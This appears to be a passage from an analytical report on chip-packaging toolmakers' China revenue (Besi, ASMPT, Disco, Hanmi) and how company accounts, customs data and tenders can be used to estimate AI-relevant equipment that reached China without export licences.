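ASMPT's *Announcement Of 2025 Audited Results For The Year Ended 31 December 2025* classifies revenue "by location of customers", which could mean the location of a multinational's head office or of its factory.

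The China figures are less certain because mainland firms often buy through trading companies in Hong Kong. ASMPT's table doesn't list Hong Kong separately, and its unnamed "Others" came to only HK$33.4 million in 2025, so sales to Hong Kong are either already in the China figure or too small to matter. Besi doesn't list Hong Kong either, but any sales billed there could be in its "Other Asia Pacific" category, which came to €53.9 million, equal to about a quarter of its China revenue.

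### China revenue since 2021

Besi (2023) gave the share of its 2021 and 2022 revenue that came from "Chinese customers", and the amounts in the table are those shares multiplied by its total revenue. The ASMPT figure for the first half of 2026 comes from the company's *Announcement Of 2026 Unaudited Interim Results* (2026). The Disco figures are regional figures from *Disco Corporation (FRA:D65)* (2026) on the financial data website Stock Analysis.

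| Company | Period | China revenue | Share of company revenue | Attribution rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besi | 2021 | About €282 million | 37.6% | "Chinese customers" |
| Besi | 2022 | About €187 million | 25.9% | "Chinese customers" |
| Besi | 2023 | – | – | – |
| Besi | 2024 | €204.3 million | 33.6% | Billing |
| Besi | 2025 | €207.2 million | 35.0% | Billing |
| ASMPT | 2024, restated | HK$5,065 million | 40.6% | Customer location |
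| ASMPT | 2025 | HK$5,670 million | 41.3% | Customer location |
| ASMPT | January to June 2026 | HK$3,759 million | 42.2% | Customer location |
| Disco | April 2023 to March 2024 | At most ¥199.9 billion | At most 65.0% | All of Asia except Japan |
| Disco | April 2024 to March 2025 | At most ¥276.0 billion | At most 70.2% | All of Asia except Japan |
| Disco | January to December 2025 | At most ¥312.9 billion | At most 73.7% | All of Asia except Japan |
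| Hanmi | 2024 | – (total sales 558.9 billion won) | – | – |
| Hanmi | 2025 | – (total sales 576.7 billion won) | – | – |

A dash means that the table has no comparable figure. Besi, ASMPT and Hanmi use calendar years, while Disco's financial year ends in March.

At average exchange rates, Besi's China revenue in 2025 was about $234 million and ASMPT's was about $727 million. The ASMPT figure is much too high as a measure of packaging machines because the company's country table also includes surface-mount technology (SMT), machines that place finished chips and other components on circuit boards. SMT brought in 46% of ASMPT's total revenue in 2025. If the mix in China were the same, about $390 million of the Chinese sales would be semiconductor equipment, but the real mix could be quite different.

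Besi's China revenue in 2025 was 26% lower than in 2021 but 11% higher than in 2022, so what the figures seem to show about the period since the controls began depends on the starting year. The fall from 2021 to 2022 had little to do with the controls, which began only in October 2022. Besi linked its weaker orders from Chinese subcontractors to phones, mainstream computers and a softening Chinese economy. "Chinese customers" may also differ from customers billed in China, since the category could leave out foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries. A comparison across the 2023 gap is therefore rough at best.

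ASMPT reports that China's share of its revenue rose from 38.1% in the first half of 2025 to 42.2% in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives a share of 43.9% for the second half, so the share fell slightly in the first half of 2026. Revenue from China kept rising over the three half-years, from HK$2,383 million to HK$3,287 million and then HK$3,759 million. The last figure is 58% higher than a year earlier, but only 14% higher than in the preceding six months.

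### What can be said about Disco and Hanmi

Disco reports sales for Japan, North America, Asia and Europe. These add up to the company's total, so "Asia" excludes Japan, but it still combines China with Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia, where Disco's customers include some of the world's largest chipmakers and packaging firms. The Asia figure is therefore only a loose upper limit on China revenue. It rose 38% in the year to March 2025, and in principle all of that growth could have come from outside China.

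Disco's financial year ends in March and is easy to mislabel. Japanese companies usually name a financial year after the calendar year in which it starts, while Stock Analysis uses the year in which it ends, so the twelve months to March 2025 can appear as either 2024 or 2025. To compare Disco with the others, an analyst can estimate calendar-year sales by adding a quarter of one financial year's sales to three-quarters of the next. Disco's securities report for the year to March 2026 gives total sales of ¥393.3 billion for the previous year and ¥436.9 billion for the latest one, which produces an estimate of ¥426.0 billion for calendar 2025. The regional figures for that calendar year add up to ¥424.5 billion, so the method works well for total sales. It would be less accurate for China if Chinese orders came in bursts.

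The table gives only total sales for Hanmi, and Korean export data can't supply the missing China figure. Companies that report China separately normally do so in the geographic note to their full accounts, which for Hanmi means its Korean-language business report and for Disco its Japanese securities report. Without those figures, any total for the four companies has to treat Hanmi as unknown and Disco as a wide range. Hanmi's missing figure matters more for HBM because so much of its business is in TC bonders.

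### One machine in several sets of books

Besi is the best documented of the four, and its accounts show why a toolmaker's China revenue need not match the customs data. The company keeps product development and ownership in Europe, where it also makes highly customised systems. It builds its other machines in Malaysia, China and Vietnam. But it booked 98.7% of its 2025 sales to outside customers through Singapore (€583.6 million of €591.3 million).

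Before a machine reaches a customer, Besi's subsidiaries sell it or the work on it to one another. These internal sales came to €718.7 million in 2025, more than the group's revenue from customers. The Swiss operation had internal sales of €403.7 million and the Malaysian operation €141.4 million, with no Malaysian sales to outside customers. These figures suggest that the Swiss company, as owner of many of the designs, pays the Malaysian operation for manufacturing and then sells the machines to the Singapore operation, although the accounts don't describe this chain explicitly.

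Suppose a subcontractor in Suzhou agrees to pay €1 million for a Besi bonder, including €30,000 for installation. Besi builds it in Malaysia and ships it directly to China in late December 2025. The buyer takes control when the machine is loaded, and pays €10,000 for freight and insurance. The bonder reaches China in January 2026. The internal prices are invented but roughly in line with the internal sales above.

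| Record | What it contains | Value | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary's books | Sale to a sister company | €350,000 | 2025 |
| Swiss subsidiary's books | Sale to a sister company | €700,000 | 2025 |
| Singapore subsidiary's books | Sale to the customer | €970,000, then €30,000 for installation | 2025 and 2026 |
| Besi's group accounts | China revenue | €970,000, then €30,000 | 2025 and 2026 |
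| Malaysian customs | Export to China | €350,000 to €970,000, depending on which invoice the exporter declares | 2025 |
| Singapore customs | Nothing | – | – |
| Dutch and Swiss customs | Nothing | – | – |
| Chinese customs | Import from Malaysia | €980,000 | 2026 |

When Besi prepares its group accounts, it removes internal sales so that it counts the bonder once. Chinese customs also counts it once, at the price the Chinese buyer pays plus freight and insurance. Over a long enough period, the bonder's value should be roughly the same in the group accounts and the Chinese import record, although the two differ on where it came from and which year it belongs to.

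Almost none of Besi's sales appear in Dutch export statistics. One table in its annual report breaks down revenue by the location of Besi's own subsidiaries, and an analyst who mistook this for customer location might conclude that Besi sells nearly everything to Singapore.

The Malaysian figure is the hardest to predict. If exporters there declare the low price charged to a sister company, Malaysia's recorded exports to China will fall well short of China's recorded imports from Malaysia. Internal pricing may explain some of the shortfall in the mirror data for Malaysia, in addition to the rerouting through Singapore. Toolmakers' accounts don't include the export declarations, so they can't show whether it does.

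Disco has a simpler version of the same structure. It manufactures mainly in Japan and sells partly through subsidiaries abroad. The parent company's own sales were ¥353.8 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Preliminary Figures for Individual Sales and Shipment Amounts* (2026). The group's sales were ¥436.9 billion, so subsidiaries must have made at least ¥83 billion of the sales to outside customers. When a subsidiary buys a grinder from the parent and resells it at a higher price, Japan's export data may record the lower price. Hanmi builds its bonders in Incheon, so its exports should be easier to trace through customs data than Besi's, but its accounts and the export data don't separate the same products.

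### Machines built inside China

If Besi instead builds the bonder at a plant in China, the Singapore subsidiary still books the sale and it counts as China revenue, but the machine may leave no import record.

Besi's costs by currency give a rough idea of how much it makes in China. In 2025, 12% of its costs were in Chinese renminbi, down from 15% in 2023, and 25% were in Malaysian ringgit, up from 23%. Besi notes that its costs in these currencies vary with the number of units each location produces. By this measure, its Chinese operation is about half the size of its Malaysian one. Both shares also include local sales and service staff, but the comparison suggests that Chinese production is far from negligible.

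ASMPT also produces in China. At the end of 2025 it had HK$1,749 million of long-term assets there, such as property, equipment and software, out of HK$4,897 million in total. It had more in China than in any other country, followed by Germany (HK$1,207 million), Singapore (HK$942 million) and Malaysia (HK$368 million). Some of those assets are offices and patents, so the figures only roughly indicate where the machines are made. ASMPT also manufactures in Singapore, where it has its headquarters, and its subsidiary there has a tax exemption until 2031 for profits from making certain semiconductor products.

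In August 2025 ASMPT announced that it would close ASMPT Equipment (Shenzhen), a Chinese subsidiary in its semiconductor business. ASMPT's *Annual Report 2025* describes the closure as optimising the company's manufacturing in China. The company could move the work to another Chinese plant, move it abroad or drop some products, and each choice would affect the customs data differently.

Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 ASMPT bonders a year, 60 from a Chinese plant and 40 from abroad. If ASMPT moved all production to Malaysia, China's imports of its bonders would rise 150%, from 40 to 100, even though customers were buying as many as before. ASMPT's China revenue would stay flat, making it the better measure of their purchases. This is the main advantage of company accounts over import data for firms with Chinese factories.

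Besi also plans to start building a new plant in Vietnam in 2026, and it says its customers have more recently migrated from China to Southeast Asia. Machines for Chinese buyers could in future arrive from Vietnam, which would appear in the customs data as a new supplier. Some of Besi's Chinese customers may also be opening factories outside China, and a billing rule is least reliable for sales to those factories.

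### When a sale counts

A toolmaker can receive an order, ship the machine and record the revenue in three different quarters. Besi records revenue when the customer takes control of the machine under the agreed shipping terms, which may be when a carrier picks it up in Malaysia or when it reaches the customer. Besi records revenue from installation and training separately, once it has done the work, and spreads the price of an extended warranty over the period it covers. These services are part of China revenue but don't pass through customs. Spare parts do pass through customs, mostly under a different code from the machines.

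Over a year, most of the resulting mismatch cancels out. If Besi shipped €10 million of machines to China every December and they all arrived in January, each year's imports would exclude that December's machines but include the previous December's, so the totals would still match. They would differ only if December shipments changed from one year to the next. If those shipments rose from €10 million to €16 million, that year's imports would be €6 million lower than Besi's shipments, a gap of about 3% of its annual China revenue.

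Disco's figures suggest an effect of about the same size. The parent company shipped ¥358.8 billion of goods in the year to March 2026 and recorded sales of ¥353.8 billion, a gap of 1.4%. Growth rates given by Japan IR imply that shipments exceeded sales by about ¥6 billion the year before. Such gaps would arise if customers take time to accept machines while the business is growing. The figures cover all of Disco's markets, so the gap for China alone could be larger.

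Over shorter periods the differences matter more, especially when orders jump. Besi's orders rose from €259.9 million in the first half of 2025 to €425.1 million in the second, when its revenue was only €299.1 million. Most of its machines take 4 to 12 weeks to deliver, but its most accurate bonders take 6 to 9 months. A Chinese firm's order for one of these bonders in the autumn of 2025 would probably not appear in China revenue until 2026. Besi's 2025 China revenue of €207.2 million is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese customers were ordering by the end of that year.

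ASMPT has a similar backlog. In the first half of 2026 it took HK$12.8 billion in orders and recorded HK$8.9 billion in revenue. Its results announcement does not list orders by country, so China's share of the difference is unclear. Some of the difference may never become revenue, since customers sometimes cancel orders. ASMPT collected HK$39 million in cancellation fees in the last quarter of 2025.

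### Restatements

The 2024 figure for ASMPT is lower than the one the company first reported because ASMPT has since decided to sell NEXX, an American subsidiary that makes machines for depositing metal on wafers, many of them for advanced packaging. Accounting rules required ASMPT to treat NEXX as a discontinued operation and remove its sales from reported revenue, including for earlier years.

ASMPT's total revenue including NEXX grew 9.8% to HK$14,521 million in 2025, which implies about HK$13,225 million for 2024. The restated 2024 total, which excludes NEXX, is HK$12,483 million, or roughly HK$740 million less. Depending on how much of that difference came from Chinese customers, the original China revenue for 2024 was between HK$5,065 million and about HK$5,800 million, or 38% to 44% of the original total. Comparing the original 2024 figure with the new 2025 figure understates growth,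 because only the 2024 figure includes NEXX. The table omits ASMPT's earlier years because the company's original figures for them also include NEXX.

ASMPT completed the sale on 3 June 2026. Later that month it gave up control of a Chinese subsidiary, Semiconductor Wet Advanced Technology, but did not class this one as a discontinued operation. The subsidiary's sales to outside customers are therefore included in the earlier figures but not the later ones, a break in the series that no restatement will correct.

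In January 2026 the company began considering whether to sell, spin off or keep its SMT business. If it sells, it would probably have to make another, much larger restatement of its China revenue to exclude the circuit-board machines. The new figure would be more useful for studying chip packaging because it would cover mainly semiconductor equipment. But it would also be much lower, and readers who missed the change might mistake the drop for a collapse in Chinese demand.

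### Exchange rates

Besi reports in euros but made 72% of its 2025 sales in dollars, so a bonder sold at the same dollar price brings in fewer euros when the dollar falls. The company's China revenue grew only 1.4% in euros between 2024 and 2025, but about 6% in dollars, from about $221 million to $234 million. These conversions use average rates of about $1.08 to the euro in 2024 and $1.13 in 2025.

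Neither growth rate measures volume exactly. Besi makes the other 28% of its sales in euros, and the currency mix in China may differ from the mix elsewhere. The company also fixes exchange rates in advance for many of its dollar orders, and the gains and losses on these contracts are included in revenue. In 2025 they came to €7.5 million, just over 1% of the total. The accounts show at most that Besi's sales to China grew by between 1% and 6% in 2025, before adjusting for any change in prices.

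ASMPT's figures need less adjustment for exchange rates because the Hong Kong dollar is tied to the US dollar. They rose 12% between 2024 and 2025 in either currency. Disco reports in yen, so a weaker yen raises the reported value of its foreign-currency sales, as it did for the Japanese exports in the previous section. When comparing companies, it is better to convert each year's figures at that year's average rate than to apply today's rate to the whole series.

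### What the auditors check

The accounting firm EY audited Besi's accounts and treated revenue as a key audit matter, one of the areas that needed most attention. It looked for two kinds of fraud: machine sales recorded before the year end that belonged in the next year, and invoices for sales that never happened. According to its report in Besi's accounts, EY compared revenue with cash received and tested individual orders. For sales close to the year end, it inspected contracts, shipping papers and documents showing that customers had accepted their machines. It found that Besi had applied its revenue policies appropriately.

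EY's audit is good evidence that Besi's sales were real and counted in the right year, but weaker evidence about which country they belong to. EY reviewed whether the notes on revenue, including the one with the country table, were adequate, but its report doesn't describe any test of where customers installed their machines. Such a test would serve little purpose in an audit of profits, because moving a sale from Malaysia to China in the table changes neither Besi's revenue nor its profit.

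EY set its materiality threshold for Besi's 2025 accounts at €7.5 million, meaning it considered errors of that size large enough to influence readers. The threshold equals 3.6% of Besi's China revenue. Besi's most accurate bonders cost between €2 million and €3.5 million each, so two of them could be recorded under the wrong country without reaching it. That error would be trivial to an investor, but it might matter to someone counting the machines that could stack HBM.

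An audit of a toolmaker's accounts can't reveal a buyer that is hiding its purpose. If a shell company orders a bonder, pays for it and signs for delivery, the auditor has the documents needed to confirm the sale. The accounts will still be correct even if the machine then goes to another factory or country.

Some figures in the table have also been checked less thoroughly than others. Deloitte audits ASMPT's annual accounts, but the figures for the first half of 2026 are unaudited. Besi's shares for 2021 and 2022 come from a results announcement rather than the notes to its financial statements. Disco's regional figures come through a data website, but they add up to the totals in its filings.

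## Which machines and which buyers matter

China revenue lumps a wire bonder for washing-machine chips together with a TC bonder for memory stacks. To learn anything about AI from the total, an analyst has to separate three categories, each narrower than the one before:

- Back-end equipment is any machine that packages chips.
- AI-relevant tools are packaging machines able to do a step needed for HBM or AI accelerators, whatever the buyer does with them.
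- Tools in AI use are the AI-relevant tools that a factory actually runs on HBM or AI accelerators.

Customs records and company accounts give a rough count of back-end equipment. An analyst needs to know each machine's model to count the tools relevant to AI. Counting the tools in use for AI also requires knowing what the factory does with them, which can change from week to week.

| Machine | AI-relevant? | What would put it in AI use | Other uses |
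|---|---|---|---|
| Wire bonder | No | Nothing | Power chips, car electronics, appliances |
| Wafer grinder | Yes, if it grinds thin enough | Thinning DRAM wafers for HBM | Power chips, phone memory |
| TC bonder | Yes | Stacking HBM or attaching an AI processor | PC processors, optical components |
| Hybrid bonder | Yes | Joining the parts of an AI processor, and later HBM | Gaming processors, research |

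Wire bonder sales are the easiest to misread, because AI demand can drive them even though the machines can't build an accelerator or an HBM stack. AI data centres need large numbers of ordinary power-management chips, and a subcontractor may buy wire bonders to package them.

The count of grinders depends heavily on whether it includes all AI-relevant tools or only those in AI use. Makers of power chips also grind their wafers thin, because current flows through the chip from top to bottom and thinner silicon resists it less. Suppose a Chinese subcontractor buys ten grinders that can all reach the thinness HBM requires, and runs eight on power chips and two on DRAM for HBM. It has ten AI-relevant tools and two in AI use. Counting only the tools in AI use reflects what the factory makes today, while counting all ten shows how far it could switch to HBM if that became more profitable or the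 government asked for it.

Even TC bonders aren't always used for AI. In the second quarter of 2026, ASMPT won a bulk order for TC bonders from a global chipmaker that wanted them for processors used in personal computers and in running AI models. Besi's TC bonder has customers in logic, memory and photonics (chips that send data as light).

Hybrid bonders are mostly at an earlier stage. By the end of 2025, Besi had received orders for more than 150 from 18 customers, including research institutes. Chipmakers already use them commercially for high-end processors, but Besi expects their use in HBM to come over the next few years. ASMPT's newest hybrid bonder had only reached the sampling stage with its main customers by mid-2026. A hybrid bonder at a Chinese memory maker would therefore more likely be used for development than for mass production.

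A fifth machine, the flip-chip bonder, matters most for the Chinese figures. It is AI-relevant because it can attach an AI processor to its substrate, but it can also attach the processor in a phone.

### What ASMPT sells in China

China's share of ASMPT's revenue stayed at 41% in 2025, while the share from the rest of Asia rose from 24% to 34%. ASMPT attributes the rise outside China largely to TC bonders, whose worldwide sales grew about 146%. It attributes its growth in China to wire bonders and die bonders sold to busy packaging subcontractors, and to circuit-board machines for AI servers and electric cars.

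The company's figures support that account. ASMPT divides its revenue into advanced packaging, which includes TC, hybrid and high-precision flip-chip bonders, and "mainstream" products. Mainstream sales in China grew around 18% in 2025, while total sales there grew 12%. Advanced packaging sales in China must have grown by less than 12%, compared with 30% worldwide. If mainstream products made up more than about two-thirds of ASMPT's Chinese sales in 2024, its advanced packaging sales there fell. The companywide mainstream share that year was 74%, so a fall is quite possible. Advanced packaging also includes machines for optical components, so sales of TC bonders in China could have risen even if the category's total was flat.

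ASMPT again attributes the rise in China's share of its revenue in the first half of 2026 mainly to wire and die bonders. Its revenue from China rose by HK$1,376 million from a year earlier, while its advanced packaging revenue from all countries rose by only about HK$385 million. Advanced packaging can therefore explain at most 28% of the Chinese increase, unless advanced packaging sales fell elsewhere. Circuit-board machines probably explain some of the rest, since their worldwide sales rose 53% and Chinese electric cars were one source of new orders.

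ASMPT reported that demand for wire and die bonders remained high from July to September 2026, which it attributed to AI infrastructure and busy subcontractors. It also reported that HBM makers were postponing some of their larger investments.

### What Besi sells in China

In its results for the first nine months of 2024, Besi (2024) said continuing weakness in Chinese end markets had held down orders, and it attributed some of its revenue growth to Taiwanese and Korean subcontractors.

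In its annual report, Besi attributes the €165 million increase in its orders in the second half of 2025 mainly to three sources: Chinese subcontractors' demand for AI applications, new purchases for photonics, and hybrid bonder orders from several customers. Besi doesn't break down the total, so the size of the Chinese part is unknown, but it was probably well below €165 million because the other two sources also contributed.

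Readers of only the quarterly headlines could have missed China's role. Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q3-25 Results* (2025) attributes the rise in orders to "Asian subcontractors," a term that also covers the big Taiwanese firms. Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) uses the same phrase for the fourth quarter. Chinese subcontractors appear separately, further down, as one reason for the chief executive's optimism about 2026.

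Most of the growth came from machines other than the most advanced ones. Besi says subcontractors bought flip-chip bonders and multi-module die attach machines, which place several different chips in one package. The subcontractors wanted these machines for photonics and for "2.5D" assembly, the side-by-side arrangement used in CoWoS. Besi links the hybrid bonder orders to logic chips but not to any country, so those orders are not evidence of Chinese purchases.

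Besi's orders more than doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The highlights of *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q2-26 and H1-26 Results* (2026) attribute the increase to photonics, hybrid bonding and data-centre chips, and don't mention China.

### How both accounts can be true

ASMPT's Chinese growth came mainly from ordinary machines, while much of Besi's order growth came from Chinese demand for AI packaging. Both can be true because the two companies sell different things. Besi makes no wire bonders or circuit-board machines, so a boom in either would leave its orders unchanged. It is the dominant supplier of accurate die-placement machines, with roughly 80% of the market for machines that place chips to within 7 microns, excluding TC bonders, according to TechInsights figures that Besi reproduces. A Chinese subcontractor expanding both its ordinary and AI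 lines could easily have bought wire bonders from ASMPT and flip-chip bonders from Besi in the same month.

A company's size also affects how visible Chinese orders are in its results. An extra €40 million of flip-chip orders from China would make up about a quarter of Besi's second-half increase, but less than a tenth of ASMPT's China revenue for half a year, where it could easily go unnoticed among sales of wire bonders and circuit-board machines.

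The two companies' statements also differ in timing, because Besi's is about orders in late 2025 and ASMPT's is about revenue. Many of those orders should appear in Besi's China revenue for 2026, which isn't yet known.

Equipment makers link some of their sales to AI, but not all of the machines involved are AI-relevant. ASMPT links wire bonder sales in China to AI infrastructure, though wire bonders are back-end equipment that isn't AI-relevant. Besi's statements linking flip-chip orders to AI are better evidence of tools in AI use, because the machines are AI-relevant and the company says what buyers want them for, although this is still a seller's description. Besi believes that about half of its 2025 orders were for AI, a figure that seems to include machines for optical components as well as for processors. Both companies have an obvious reason to label sales this way when investors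 are paying a premium for anything to do with AI.

### Chinese memory makers

For HBM, the most important buyers are the memory makers, because they normally stack the dies. Less is known about them than about the other buyers.

The most direct claim is in TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025), a summary of Korean press reports. Citing the newspaper Money Today, it says TC bonder orders were rising as Chinese memory makers expanded production of HBM2, an older generation. The claim is plausible because companies need bonders to stack HBM and Hanmi is the obvious supplier. But the summary identifies no source at Hanmi or its customers and doesn't say which Chinese companies placed the orders. It also gives no number of machines, so the orders could be for a handful of test machines or a hundred for a production line.

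According to the same article, nearly 90% of Hanmi's sales in the first quarter of 2025 came from abroad. That doesn't show how much it sold to China, because the American memory maker Micron was a major foreign buyer. TrendForce, citing another Korean outlet, The Elec, reports that Micron ordered around 50 TC bonders.

Hanmi is trying to sell in China. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) reports that the company sponsored the SEMICON China trade fair in Shanghai in March 2026 and used it to show its first TC bonders for 2.5D assembly. Those machines would suit packaging subcontractors as well as memory makers, so Hanmi may attract a wider range of Chinese customers. But the fair attracts companies from around the world, and launching a product there doesn't show that Hanmi has sold any in China.

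ASMPT's memory orders probably came from outside China. In 2025 it won orders from several memory makers for TC bonders to stack 12-layer HBM4, the newest generation. The Korean outlet Business Post, as cited by TrendForce, reported that Chinese companies were aiming only for the older HBM3 by 2026, so the HBM4 buyers were almost certainly not Chinese. This fits ASMPT's statement that TC bonders lifted its sales in the rest of Asia.

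### Chinese packaging subcontractors

The evidence that Chinese subcontractors bought AI-relevant tools is better because it comes from a named seller's annual report, though the report treats them as a group. Besi's customer list includes JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and a smaller Chinese firm, Forehope, but doesn't link any of them to a particular machine or year. The list also includes Unisem, a Malaysian subcontractor with a plant in Chengdu, and InnoLight, a Chinese maker of optical transceivers, the modules that carry data between servers. A machine sold to InnoLight could count as AI demand even if it is never used on AI processors.

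No customer accounted for more than 10% of Besi's revenue in 2025, so no single Chinese company can have bought more than about €59 million of its equipment and services. Besi's €207 million of China revenue must therefore have come from at least four customers.

ASMPT's sales are even more spread out. Its five largest customers accounted for about 19% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if all five were Chinese, more than half of its China revenue would have come from smaller buyers. Only a few Chinese companies can make HBM or package large AI processors. We would therefore expect a long list of small customers if most of the sales were ordinary bonders and circuit-board machines.

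Chinese subcontractors are less likely to have placed ASMPT's biggest recent orders for TC bonders. In July 2026 ASMPT received orders for more than 50 from packaging subcontractors it doesn't name, but it links its earlier orders of this type to partners of its "leading advanced logic customer", presumably TSMC. A US rule makes it hard for Chinese firms to do that work. According to Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, shipments of advanced chips have needed a licence since April 2025 if they go through a packaging firm that the US government hasn't approved, and no Chinese subcontractor is on the approved list. Chinese subcontractors' AI work is therefore more likely to be for Chinese chip designers.

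### Foreign-owned plants and joint ventures

Some of the packaging machines in China belong to foreign companies. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments, which mainly make power, analogue and automotive chips, are all Besi customers with packaging plants in China. A flip-chip bonder in one of these plants is AI-relevant but probably not used for AI. Samsung and SK hynix also package memory in China. A TC bonder at one of their plants would be more ambiguous, because it could stack HBM, but for a company that already makes HBM in Korea. Neither Besi nor ASMPT discloses how much of its China revenue comes from foreign-owned plants, so an analyst can't subtract those sales.

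Tongfu's joint ventures with the American chip designer AMD are harder to classify. In 2016 AMD sold 85% of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund provided roughly three-quarters of the money. AMD kept 15% and remains a very large customer. Wilcox reports that AMD bought $1.5 billion of services and products from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, up 25% from a year earlier.

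A new flip-chip bonder in Suzhou may therefore be used throughout its life to package AMD processors for ordinary computers. TSMC, not Tongfu, packages AMD's MI300X accelerator. But Tongfu controls the plants, and AMD gave them a permanent, royalty-free licence to use its packaging technology for other customers too. Tongfu was not on any US export control list when Wilcox wrote in April 2026, so the rules for listed buyers did not apply to it.

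For AI, the important question is whether these plants package chips for Huawei. In a December 2016 filing to China's securities regulator, Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. Wilcox found no later public filing that documents the use of AMD's technology for other customers, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The 2016 filing is good evidence of a business relationship, but it predates the export controls by almost six years and doesn't show that any particular machine is used for AI.

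Trade and company data can also miss equipment that packages Chinese firms' chips outside China. If Huawei's Ascend chips were packaged in Penang, they would add to its supply, but the bonder used would appear in Malaysia's imports, and its maker might never count the sale as China revenue.

### What tenders, prospectuses and customer lists add

Company documents such as the Tongfu filing are worth reading alongside sales totals because they can link a plant to a chip designer, which customs data and a toolmaker's accounts cannot do. Three types of document are useful, and each has a different weakness.

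Procurement notices come closest to a list of machines. When a Chinese buyer purchases equipment through public tender, the notices may include the type of machine, the quantity, the winning supplier and the site. A notice for four TC bonders at a memory plant would show that the tools are AI-relevant and who owns them. It would also be strong evidence of intended AI use, since a memory maker has few other reasons to buy them. But private companies can often negotiate directly with a supplier and publish nothing. An analyst who removes cancelled tenders and repeat notices for the same purchase can therefore add up the rest to get a minimum count.

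A prospectus, which a company publishes before selling shares, covers more of the business in less detail. Chinese prospectuses normally describe the main customers and suppliers and the projects that the new money will pay for, sometimes with an equipment budget. They can show that a subcontractor intends to build a 2.5D packaging line, though the plan may change after the share sale. If the company buys through a distributor, the prospectus may list the distributor as the supplier instead of Hanmi or Besi. Companies can also withhold some customers' names as commercial secrets.

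Toolmakers' customer lists are the easiest source to find but the least informative. Besi's list confirms that several Chinese subcontractors, including JCET, buy its equipment, but it doesn't show which machines they bought or how many.

The documents are most useful together. Suppose a subcontractor's prospectus describes a planned 2.5D line in Jiangsu, a tender notice records an award for twelve flip-chip bonders at the same site, and a later annual report names an AI chip designer as a major customer. Together they make it likely that the bonders are used for AI chips, though none of them proves it alone. The tender notice also gives the number of machines, which an analyst could compare with the toolmaker's China revenue for that year.

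## Estimating how much uncontrolled equipment arrived

There appears to be no published estimate of how many packaging machines reached China without needing an export licence. The closest figures cover front-end equipment, all chipmaking equipment together, or toolmakers' worldwide sales. The companies' accounts allow a rough estimate, but several of its inputs are guesses, which together can change the result by a factor of more than eight.

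### The nearest published figures

The biggest study, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, examined the China revenue of five large toolmakers from 2022 to 2024, including how much came from state-owned buyers. According to Quartz, it found $38 billion in lawful sales, 66% more than in 2022. None of the five companies specialises in packaging. Lawful sales can also include controlled equipment sold under licence. The committee notes that BIS put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List in 2020 and then granted licences to sell it equipment.

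SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* starts from the buyer instead, estimating that Huawei's network of chip factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign wafer-fabrication equipment in 2024. This avoids having to guess who bought the machines, the worst problem with the toolmakers' accounts. But the figure covers only front-end equipment, and SemiAnalysis says the network is also meant to build up advanced packaging.

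CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analyses the revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights. The data don't record where each sale took place, so they can't give a figure for China. The category names can also be misleading, because CSET's "advanced packaging" tools are front-end types of machine adapted for packaging, and TC and hybrid bonders are counted separately as bonding tools. Chinese toolmakers gained four percentage points of the market for "advanced packaging" tools between 2019 and 2024, but they lost share in the categories that include bonders.

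The best precedent for a method is Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022), which estimated what the October 2022 controls would cost American toolmakers. Its top-down estimate started with the companies' China revenue and assumed they would lose sales in proportion to the share of China's chipmaking affected. The same approach can be used to estimate sales that the controls didn't stop, though it takes more steps.

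### The calculation

The value of uncontrolled, AI-relevant machines going to the buyers of concern is

*V* = *R* × *a* × *u* × *b*

and the number of machines is *N* = *V* / *p*, where

- *R* is the toolmaker's China revenue,
- *a* is the share of that revenue from AI-relevant tools,
- *u* is the share of those tools that needed no licence on the date of sale,
- *b* is the share of what remains that went to buyers of concern,
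- *p* is the average price of a machine.

"Buyers of concern" here means Chinese-owned companies that make HBM or package AI processors, or could plausibly start. This includes the memory makers and the large packaging subcontractors, but not foreign-owned plants or Chinese firms that package only simple chips. The estimate would be much smaller if it counted only companies with a documented link to Huawei.

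Each share has to apply to what is left after the previous step. Suppose that half of a company's China revenue comes from AI-relevant tools and half comes from buyers of concern. Multiplying the shares gives 25%, which is right only if the type of tool is unrelated to the type of buyer. If the buyers of concern bought all the AI-relevant tools, the true figure is 50%, and if they bought none, it is zero. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because a plant packaging car chips has less use for a very accurate bonder. So *b* should probably be higher than the buyers' share of total revenue.

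| Factor | Besi | ASMPT | Hanmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| China revenue | Observed, except for 2023 | Observed for 2024 and 2025, but includes circuit-board machines | Unknown |
| AI-relevant share | Observed worldwide, assumed for China | Partly inferred from growth rates | Near 100% for TC bonders |
| Share not controlled | Inferred from the rules | Inferred, and doubtful after December 2024 | Inferred from the rules |
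| Share to buyers of concern | Assumed | Assumed | Press reports, without numbers |
| Unit price | Published range for the most accurate machines | Unknown | Press estimate |

The share not controlled, *u*, is the least troublesome of the inferred factors, because the China-wide US list never included bonders and most of these sales fell outside the other US rules. Besi also says that trade restrictions did not hurt its revenue or orders in 2024 or 2025, which one would expect if few of its machines needed a licence. So *u* is close to 100% for Besi, provided that Dutch and other national controls didn't cover the machines either.

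### Besi in 2025

Besi's China revenue of €207.2 million is the upper limit for this estimate. According to its annual report, about 70% of its worldwide revenue was for advanced packaging, and about 60% was for devices that need chips placed to within 7 microns. If the same shares held in China, the estimate would fall to €145 million or €124 million.

These filters are alternatives. Both percentages are shares of the whole company's revenue, and both filters exclude mostly the same ordinary machines. Multiplying the percentages would wrongly give 42%, or €87 million, because it would subtract many of those machines twice.

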